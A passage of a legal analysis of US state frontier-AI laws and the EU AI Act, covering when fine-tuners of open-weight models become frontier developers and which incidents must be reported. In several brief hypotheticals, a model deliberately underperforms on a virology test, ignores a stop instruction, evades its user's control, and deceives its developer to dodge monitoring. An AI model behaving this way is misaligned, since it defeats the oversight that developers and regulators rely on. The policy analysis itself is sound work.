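Two provisions give weaker support to the reading that fine-tuners inherit the original model's compute. Courts must construe California's act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to alert the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's exemption for universities also makes more sense if compute is inherited, because it then protects every university laboratory in the state that adapts a frontier model. Hardly any university could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption would cover almost nobody if only a developer's own compute counted. However, legislatures do write some exemptions simply to reassure people, and the same section exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that could conceivably carry out large runs one day.

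Whether a fine-tuner counts as a frontier developer is less clear in Illinois. The state defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" that meets the specification, with no separate condition about what the person has used. The more natural meaning is probably still that the person uses that much compute in their own training, but an attorney general would have an easier case against a fine-tuner in Illinois than in California.

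### What lawyers and legislators have made of it

California's legislative record doesn't discuss fine-tuners, but it leans towards counting only the compute a developer used itself. Legislative staff prepared the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), 18 days before the bill became law. The analysis describes the bill's main targets as those who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and the smaller companies it covers as developers "who only reach the compute threshold". Both phrases attribute the compute to the developer rather than the model. The analysis also repeats the condition about the compute a person has used but omits the rule that adds compute from earlier training. This omission is not strong evidence, but it suggests that nobody on the committee was thinking about people who fine-tune models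 that others trained.

By contrast, Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute seems to require a developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model to include the base model's training compute. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

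Curl also warns that under the opposite rule, companies such as Cursor, the legal AI firm Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could build on open weights and offer capabilities close to the frontier without ever coming under the law. Curl would therefore count cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business.

These are sensible worries, but Curl's legal argument concerns the definition of a frontier model, where the compute is cumulative. It doesn't address the condition about the person, which is the main support for the own-compute reading. Much like the statute, Gluck describes the model's compute as cumulative and the developer as a person who intends to use the required amount. For Illinois, Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* assures businesses that the law is not aimed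 at the AI tools most of them build or customise. That may be true only because most such tools are far below the threshold.

The New York office that receives incident reports can adopt rules to implement the law, so it could state how it treats fine-tuners, but it cannot rewrite the statute. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition, although Curl describes the department as able to update it. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, according to the Assembly committee, but the legislature removed that power.

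### A frontier model with no frontier developer

The own-compute reading has an awkward consequence. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a modifier with no connection to it adds 2 × 10²⁵:

9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

The derivative is over the threshold, so it appears to be a frontier model. The original developer's model is below the threshold, so the company isn't a frontier developer unless it has trained something larger. The modifier used a fifth of the required compute, so it isn't a frontier developer either. If the derivative then helps someone cause a disaster, no one has to report it under any of the three laws.

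Of the possible readings, only inheritance makes anyone responsible for the derivative. The rule adds changes that "the developer" makes. If that means only the original developer, a stranger's compute doesn't count, so the derivative could fall outside the laws completely and nobody would have to report on it. Under inheritance, the modifier is responsible, which is plausible because a company that can pay for this much compute could also afford to test its model. If Nvidia H100 chips rent for $2.49 an hour and run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 2 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $35 million.

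The EU test doesn't cover this modifier either, because 2 × 10²⁵ is only 22 per cent of the original compute. But the original model's compute is nine times the EU threshold for systemic risk, so its provider has to monitor the model and report serious incidents involving it. The same company may not have to report anything to the three states, even incidents involving the unmodified version.

Other combinations give different results:

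| Original compute | Added by the modifier | Derivative's total | Modifier is a frontier developer if it inherits compute | Modifier is a frontier developer on its own compute | New provider under the EU's one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No (22%) |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes (83%) |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes (200%) |
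| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No (far below 1%) |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes (55%) |

When the original model is below the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the EU test covers most of the modifiers that the own-compute reading leaves out. A modifier falls outside the EU test if it adds less than a third of the original compute, which keeps the derivative's total below four thirds of the original. That total can exceed 10²⁶ only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10²⁵. The modifiers that neither system covers therefore started from models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a fairly narrow range.

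The gap could be wider for companies that cooperate. All three laws add affiliates' revenue together to decide whether a developer is large, but none of them adds affiliates' compute. On the own-compute reading, one subsidiary could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company could add another 5 × 10²⁵ without either becoming a frontier developer. The New York and Illinois laws might still cover the two companies together, because they define a person to include a group of persons "acting in concert". California's chapter doesn't define a person, so its attorney general would need another argument, perhaps that the two companies were really one developer.

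Merging models raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone averages the weights of two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The definition refers to a single original training run and a single preceding model, so it is unclear whether the merged model's total is 6 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶. It is also debatable whether averaging counts as training.

Distillation is simpler under the text of the law, because a student model that starts from random weights does not modify a preceding model, so the teacher's compute is left out of the total. Curl suggests that California may need to count that compute, because a developer could otherwise train a huge teacher and release a smaller student with similar abilities. That developer would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but it would not have to report incidents involving the student.

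### Which open-weight models reach the threshold

Several prominent open-weight models fall well short of 10²⁶ operations. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, which the company released in 2024, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version. For DeepSeek-V3, the company's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours sets an upper limit. The chips could perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so even at full speed they could not have exceeded

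(2.788 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Real training runs are much slower than that. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to its model card, which means at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is also below the threshold, so this model, which OpenAI tried to make dangerous in biology, is not a frontier model in any of the three states.

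The Assembly committee's analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model. R1 is V3 with about 5 per cent more training, so it is far below the threshold in the definition the committee was considering. The committee was using the term loosely, for the most capable models of the day, so a model can easily seem to be at the frontier and still be outside the law.

A modifier can often make a rough check without the developer's help. The number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold is 10²⁶ divided by six times the active parameters. For Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion, this is

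10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁴,

or 520 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Even a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion. This eases a problem that Curl raises, which is that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen. A modifier that can count the parameters may be able to rule out 10²⁶ without knowing the exact figure. The check is less reliable for models that have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, since token counts for the main training run leave that out.

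Cursor's Composer 2 probably isn't a frontier model either. If a quarter of its training compute came from Kimi K2.5, the total would exceed 10²⁶ operations only if training Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would require about 130 trillion tokens. Cursor could therefore be the provider of a top-tier model in the EU but have no reporting duty for it in its home state of California.

These figures will soon be out of date because developers keep training larger models, and a company that publishes a model's weights may say little about how it trained the model. A model with a low compute total may also be close to the frontier. Curl points out that a distilled model can rival its teacher with far less training compute, so an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities could stay under the threshold.

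California and Illinois, but not New York, encourage frontier developers to voluntarily report incidents involving models below the threshold. This encouragement applies only to companies that are already frontier developers because of another model, so it doesn't cover developers whose models are all below the threshold, or most of those who modify models.

### What the revenue tier changes

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. It must also publish a basic transparency report for each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois also require them to file a disclosure statement, and from 2028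 Illinois will require independent audits.

The revenue test counts a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer is therefore a large frontier developer if it meets the compute test. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a company can move in or out of the category every January.

The penalties for failing to report an incident reach only the large companies:

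| | Who can be fined for not reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois entry is based on section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same penalty amounts for the enacted law. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

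New York's office can charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The charge applies to disclosures required by the same section, which requires them only from large frontier developers. Read without that limit, the provision could cover a business that merely runs downloaded weights, and the law never defines "large frontier model."

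A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less therefore has a legal duty to report but faces no stated fine for failing to do so. A start-up could be in this position, because on the same assumptions about chip prices and speed, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $175 million, which it could raise from investors well before it had many customers. It would still have reasons to comply, such as its reputation, its investors' lawyers and the prospect of passing $500 million later. In California, an employee responsible for handling safety incidents who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation can also sue the company, whatever its revenue.

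The dispute over inherited compute matters less to small modifiers because of the revenue tier. A student who fine-tunes a frontier model can't be fined for failing to report, even if the student becomes a frontier developer. The dispute matters much more to companies like Airbnb, which would immediately become large frontier developers if they inherit compute from a model above the threshold. They would then have every duty in the statute and face penalties for violations. These companies also have the most money to spend on arguing that only their own compute counts.

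### California's review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the state's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until June 2026.

The statute lists what the department must consider, including the views of the open-source community. The department should prefer definitions that let people know before training whether the law will cover them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Counting inherited compute does badly on all three criteria when the original developer keeps its figures secret. Counting only the modifier's own compute does better on the first two, since a modifier knows how much it plans to use, but outsiders would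 still have to trust the modifier's figure, as they did with Cursor.

The governor's office has proposed much larger changes. On 18 November 2026 it announced a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends setting baseline standards for all AI companies, requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, expanding incident reporting, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

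These recommendations do not change who must report now. A standard for "all AI companies" could cover companies that fine-tune someone else's model and that the compute threshold leaves out, but only if the legislature counts them as AI companies for this purpose.

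## When an event in a derivative is the original developer's incident under state law

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The phrase comes from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's law with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and Illinois later adopted the same words. None of the three legislatures defined "pertaining to" or "its".

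An incident involving an unmodified copy is clearly reportable. Once someone else has changed the weights, the developer has to decide whether the event still pertains to "its" model and is one of the four kinds that count as incidents.

### Whether a derivative is still "its" model

On a narrow reading, a developer's models are only the ones it trained itself. Two parts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) support this. The rule for counting compute includes changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that a changed model is a different model from the original. The act also encourages developers to report incidents "pertaining to foundation models that are not frontier models", without the "its" that appears in the mandatory duty. A court might conclude that the legislature used "its" in the mandatory duty to exclude other people's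 models. Illinois has the same pair of clauses, but New York has no voluntary clause, so this second argument isn't available there.

Under the wider reading, an incident can pertain to the original model even if it happened in a copy that someone else had changed, whether or not that copy still counts as the original developer's. If a modifier removes a model's refusals and a poisoner then uses knowledge from the original training, the deaths are closely connected to the original model. The laws also treat modification by others as a normal result of release, since deploying a model includes making it available for modification. A large developer must also explain how it decides when "its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report. Under that wording, a substantially modified model can still be the developer's, although the provision is probably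 about the developer's own updates.

As in the EU, the wider reading seems better when the original model's abilities contributed materially to the harm. "Pertaining to" is a loose phrase, and all three laws already define catastrophic risk in terms of material contribution. The argument for the wider reading is strongest in California, where courts must construe the act liberally. It is much weaker if the modifier supplied the dangerous ability. Even in the poisoning case, a developer would have a respectable argument for the narrow reading.

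The narrow reading also leaves a gap in the voluntary clauses. They cover only models that are not frontier models, so they do not encourage the developer to report on someone else's derivative if that derivative is a frontier model. The developer could still report through the channel open to the public.

### What New York's governor wrote about modified models

The only official statement on this point is in the memorandum Hochul issued when she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (number 76 in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*). She signed on condition that legislators would immediately amend the act, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment, and the memorandum summarises what they had agreed.

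*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the relevant sentence. When a frontier developer files "an incident report, if any" about a frontier model "modified by an unaffiliated third party", it may describe the limits of its knowledge of the incident.

This somewhat supports the wider reading, because the permission would have little purpose if the original developer never had to report on a model that a stranger had modified. Hochul also called the modified model "a frontier model" and did not suggest that the modification had turned it into something else.

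But "if any" means that there may be no report to file. The phrase could mean that such reports are voluntary, or only that there may never be an incident to report. A lawyer may also have added it so that nobody could cite the memorandum as the source of a duty. The sentence shows that the governor's office expected original developers to file some such reports, but not that it thought they were required to.

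The final statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not contain the sentence, probably because the sentence was unnecessary. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the developer may amend it later. Even without the sentence, a developer that knows very little can write a short report and explain what it doesn't know. A developer could argue that the legislature left the sentence out because it rejected the idea of reports on derivatives, but that explanation is less convincing.

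The memorandum is not law, and S. 8828 repealed the text that Hochul signed with it. A court could still treat the memorandum as evidence of what the governor and the legislature had agreed, but the evidence would probably be weak, given the missing sentence and the words "if any".

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the governor's position more broadly, as allowing companies to qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The sentence about modified models deals only with what the developer knows, but a separate clause in the final statute comes closer to this description.

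### New York's clause on other people's responsibility

Under section 1427 of New York's law, a large frontier developer can still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If the model is open-weight, the obvious candidates are whoever modified it and whoever used the derivative.

The clause does not excuse a failure to report. The attorney general can seek a penalty for not filing, and a company may have to report harm it didn't cause. If anything, the clause slightly favours the wider reading, because the legislature evidently expected developers to face questions about incidents that were other people's fault. But those people could equally be hackers, or customers using the developer's own service.

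California and Illinois have no such clause. This probably makes little difference, since a company accused of causing harm can normally argue that someone else is to blame even if no statute says it can. Developers may worry more that a report will help people who sue them. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but their laws do not address whether a court could order a company to produce its report in a lawsuit.

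### Unauthorised modification of published weights

One kind of incident is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough, so the harm can be far smaller than a catastrophe. Unauthorised exfiltration makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. It is harder to tell whether a modification is unauthorised, because the laws do not specify who has to authorise it.

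Presumably the developer authorises modifications through its licence. A permissive licence that lets anyone modify the model for any purpose authorises even the removal of its refusals, regardless of what happens next. If the licence forbids harmful uses, the answer depends on its wording. Some licences might give permission only to people who respect the restrictions, so someone who retrains the model to help poisoners never had permission to modify it. Others might let everyone modify the model and separately make users promise not to cause harm. A poisoner would break that promise, but the modification would still be authorised, and unauthorised *use* is not on the law's list.

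In the poisoning case, the original developer's duty to report could therefore depend on the wording of its licence, which doesn't affect how dangerous the derivative is. A developer could even narrow that duty by releasing its model under a licence with no restrictions.

An attorney general might counter that "unauthorized" applies only to access, so any modification leading to a death counts. The grammar barely allows this reading, which would also cover a developer's own routine update if it led to an injury. Few people would call that a security incident.

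A more basic objection is that a modifier changes their own copy and leaves the developer's intact, and the legislatures may have been thinking only of break-ins. The laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The definition of an incident omits the word "unreleased", and supporters of wider coverage can argue that this was deliberate. Even so, a derivative fits this kind of incident well only if the licence clearly withheld permission for the modification.

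California's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that covers property damage as well as injury, and all foundation models rather than only frontier models. The legislature did not use that version for the reporting duty.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The kind of incident that fits derivatives best is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. The laws define this risk by the harm that "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model could contribute to. Publishing weights for others to modify is a form of deployment, so it is the developer's own act. A disaster that a derivative later makes possible can be a consequence of that act, even if someone else built or used the derivative.

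All three laws exclude from deployment any release made primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois adds "researching". A developer that published weights under a research-only licence might therefore argue that it had not deployed the model in Illinois's legal sense. This wouldn't help much, because developing the model also counts.

The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only foreseeable risks. Removing refusals takes few resources and is well known, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The developer would have a better argument if a modifier had spent months teaching the model virology. So the harder a derivative's new ability was to foresee, the weaker the developer's duty to report harm done with it. The European Commission, by contrast, treats unforeseeable changes as a reason to give the modifier duties.

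The harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a pathogen kills 12 people and seriously injures 30 before doctors contain it, the total is 42, so this kind of incident has probably not occurred. Information the model provides doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model.

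The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out an important type of misuse. A hacker who directs a derivative step by step through an attack on a power grid could cause billions of dollars of damage without meeting any of them, because the hacker supervises the attack and keeps control of the model, and no such weapon is involved.

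### Loss of control

An incident also occurs when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, but the laws do not specify whose control. It cannot sensibly be the developer's control over copies of the weights, because a developer gives that up on purpose by publishing them. If publishing counted as loss of control, any injury connected with any copy would be an incident.

The better reading of "control" is control over the model's behaviour by whoever is running it. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user", so the legislatures recognised that users can lose control too. Suppose a hospital uses a derivative to manage drug orders, and the model ignores an instruction to stop and injures a patient. The hospital has lost control of the model, and one injury is enough to make the event an incident.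 A hospital that only uses the model is not a frontier developer, so the original developer may be the only company that could have a duty to report.

The original developer could reply that this was an ordinary software malfunction, perhaps caused by the hospital's settings. The laws do not define the difference between a malfunction and a loss of control. They are clearer about deliberate misuse. A derivative that helps a poisoner is doing what its user asked, so nobody has lost control of it.

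### Deception of the developer

An event without actual harm counts as an incident only if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to get around that developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A copy on a stranger's computer can rarely meet this description, because the original developer has no controls or monitoring there. Deceiving the modifier is not enough unless the modifier is also a frontier developer. A derivative could still deceive the original developer when it interacts with the original developer's systems, for example by posing as an ordinary customer to avoid monitoring on the hosted service.

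The developer might also download a derivative, test its knowledge of virology, and discover that the model deliberately gave poor answers to hide what it knew. The exception would not apply, because the developer didn't design the test to provoke deception. If the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer might have to report the deception, but not the knowledge of virology, even though nobody had been hurt.

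### Learning of an incident from the news

The developer of an open-weight model may well learn of an incident from a newspaper or a research paper. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 March that a derivative helped cause a disaster, and the developer confirms on 10 March that the derivative was based on its weights. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on 16 March if reading the article counts as discovery and on 25 March if discovery requires confirmation. In New York and Illinois, a detailed and credible article could by itself support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make the report due on 4 March. Hochul's memorandum mentioned only the developer's own determination, but the final New York law added the reasonable-belief test, so a developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. None of the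 laws expressly requires developers to search for news about derivatives, although large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they identify incidents.

### A capability found before anyone is hurt

In the earlier example, a university laboratory finds that a derivative can guide a novice through difficult virology work. We assume here that the original model is above the compute threshold and that the derivative still counts as the original developer's model. The developer reads the laboratory's paper and agrees with it.

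| Kind of incident | Harm required | Effect of the laboratory's finding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | One death or injury | No report, even if the modifier broke the licence |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No report, however likely the harm |
| Loss of control | One death or injury | No report |
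| Deception of the developer | None | No report, unless the model also deceived the developer |

The 24-hour emergency rule doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident already exists and threatens imminent death or serious injury. If the developer learned that someone was about to use the derivative to release a pathogen, it would have good reason to call the police, but this rule would not clearly require it to.

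California's bill originally defined incidents more broadly, but after opposition from industry the legislature limited some kinds to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, as DWT noted in 2025. A laboratory's finding about a derivative might well have met that test. The 2026 amendments replaced the test with California's list, so it would be difficult to persuade a court that the legislature still meant to include dangerous capabilities.

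Other duties could still affect what a developer does with the finding. For example, a frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though it could comply by saying nothing. If it had assured the public that nobody could cheaply teach its model virology, repeating that claim after reading the paper would risk violating this duty, although the laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith.

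A large developer must also follow its own published framework, a duty that begins in Illinois in 2028. If the company promises in its framework to tell the government about dangerous derivatives, the attorney general can seek a penalty when it breaks that promise, but no state requires it to make one. The regular summaries that large developers send to the states cover risks from the developers' internal use of their models, not from copies that other people run.

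Developers can tell the government voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes briefing an agency on a novel capability as voluntary information sharing, separate from formal incident reporting.

New York could go further without a new statute. The office that receives incident reports may make rules and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California gave its agency no comparably broad power to make rules. New York's office could perhaps require developers to report dangerous capabilities they learn about in derivatives, or restore the governor's sentence about the limits of a developer's knowledge. A developer would probably object that the power to "consider" a requirement doesn't include the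 power to impose it, and that the legislature already chose a list of incidents based mostly on actual harm.

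## Who must report, according to who finds the capability

Suppose a derivative of an open-weight model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, and nobody has been harmed. Who must report this to an authority depends partly on who discovers it. In the first three of the five cases below, the original developer trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This puts the model in the EU's top tier and above the frontier-model threshold in all three states, so each law is as likely as possible to apply.

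In California, New York and Illinois, who finds a capability hardly affects who must report it. A capability that has hurt nobody and deceived no developer is not a critical safety incident, so nobody has to file an incident report. The dispute over who counts as a frontier developer affects only some lesser duties. In the EU, who must report depends much more on who finds the capability.

### The original developer's own testers

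Six months after the original developer publishes a model, its testers fine-tune the same weights on virology papers to see what a modifier could achieve, and they get the dangerous result. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a model that its own developer trains further still counts as the same model, so the developer is clearly responsible for the model in which the capability was found.

If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it must update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office, unless the report already allowed for such a result. This duty is fairly certain, because a developer whose own staff ran the test could hardly claim that it lacked reasonable grounds for doubt.

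A developer that has not signed has no express duty to tell the AI Office what it found, so it can keep quiet until the AI Office asks. After that, an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

The states almost certainly require no incident report. But a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The weights in this case are already public, so the duty applies only to the next release. Under the New York State Senate's text, the developer may redact the summary to protect public safety if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. A careful developer would surely redact instructions for making a model dangerous, so outsiders might learn very little from the published summary.

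The best-documented tests of this kind took place before release. Wallace and colleagues published their attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous on 5 August 2025, so regulators could read it at the same time as everyone else. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason before.

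Developers have weaker reasons to run such tests after release. They cannot repair the copies that people have downloaded, and a bad result may create paperwork for EU regulators and evidence for a future lawsuit. However, the Code's six-monthly updates give signatories a reason to test their most capable models after release.

### A start-up and its own cheap fine-tune

Suppose a start-up spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning the model for a biology product, and an employee notices that the model now has a dangerous capability. The start-up is far below the one-third threshold for being a provider, so it has no duty to report the capability to the Commission, the AI Office or the original developer.

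That answer is likely but not certain, because expert-level help with a biological weapon could count as a significant change in capability however little compute it took. If the AI Office took that view, it probably wouldn't punish a small company for relying on the published figure, but it could ask the company to meet a provider's duties from then on.

Recent work involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests how little such a change may cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that predict protein sequences and left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, recovered its ability to predict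 viral sequences after 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which cost between $47 and $79. The researchers had trained it on about 315 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

for the original training. Recovery took between 0.25 and 0.42 per cent of that. A modifier would have to spend roughly 80 to 135 times as much to reach a third.

The tests measured how well the models predicted viral sequences and the effects of mutations, which is far short of making a virus. The low price also assumes the modifier already has suitable data. But developers have used the same safeguard in real open-weight biology models, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited this filtering to justify releasing weights. A start-up that undid the filtering in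 a protein model would be even further outside the rules than one that fine-tuned a chatbot, because protein models don't meet the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models.

Under state law, the start-up has no incident to report. If the original model's compute counts toward its total, it becomes a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when it releases the derivative. But a small company's report covers only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. So even under the widest reading of the statutes, the start-up does not have to disclose what it found.

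Unlike everyone else in these cases, the start-up may hold the only copy of the model, and it can delete the weights or keep them private. None of the four laws clearly requires it to do either, but a company that knowingly published such a model would have a weak defense if a victim later sued for negligence.

### A company above the one-third threshold

A larger company continues the model's training with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, 35 per cent of the original compute, which makes it a provider under the Commission's test. Its evaluation team then finds the capability. The company could in theory argue that the modification was not significant, but its own finding would defeat that argument.

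The company must notify the Commission, but the notice need not mention the finding. If the company has signed the Code, the AI Office learns of the finding from its Model Report, which must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Given this finding, the company would need very strong safeguards to make that case for a model it planned to publish as open weights. If its testers find the capability after release, the company is in the same position as the original developer in the first case. A company that has not signed the Code must also notify the Commission, but again has no express duty to volunteer the finding.

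Whether a company that modifies a model must report a dangerous capability depends largely on the size of the original model. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴, it uses two thirds of the original compute and is clearly a provider. But the total is only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the law does not presume systemic risk. The company need not tell anyone that its model can help make a weapon unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

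The state laws again require no incident report. In the example with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, however, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases the model if it inherits the original compute and has revenue above $500 million. Whether it inherits the compute is disputed, but the better reading is that it does not, so the summary is probably not compulsory and the public may learn nothing.

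### An evaluator testing a stranger's derivative

Suppose a university group downloads a model from a hosting site, tests it and finds a dangerous capability. An anonymous user made the model by modifying a Chinese one trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The group almost certainly does not have to report the capability to anyone in any of the four jurisdictions, because it neither made the model nor put it on the market. The same is true of an independent evaluator outside a university, so New York's exemption for academic research makes no difference here.

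The anonymous modifier probably has no duty either, for the same reasons as the start-up. None of the three state laws covers the original developer, because its model is too small to be a frontier model. Its location is a lesser obstacle, since the Illinois act can apply to developers outside the state, as the law firm Clark Hill points out.

In the EU, the provider's duties depend on which Chinese model it was. DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so its provider has no duty to assess or report such risks. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be in the top tier, and its provider would have to take the group's finding into account once it knew of it. So if a group showed convincingly that a freely available derivative of V3 helps novices make a weapon, none of these four laws would require anyone to tell an authority.

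Evaluators often fine-tune a model to find out what it can do, which makes them modifiers too. The EU exclusion for models developed solely for scientific research probably covers a university that keeps the modified weights private. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if the university published the weights so that others could check its work.

A recipient would also want to know how good the evidence was. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. A model that answers written questions well may still give little practical help. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on such studies, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

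### What evaluators have found, and whom they told

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST since renamed CAISSI, has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a statement quoted by NIST. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

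CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the evaluation closest to the biological example. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, as any modifier could. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI scored compliance and detail, not correctness, so the result shows more about how readily the model answers than about how capable it is. CAISI also did not test a version with the refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

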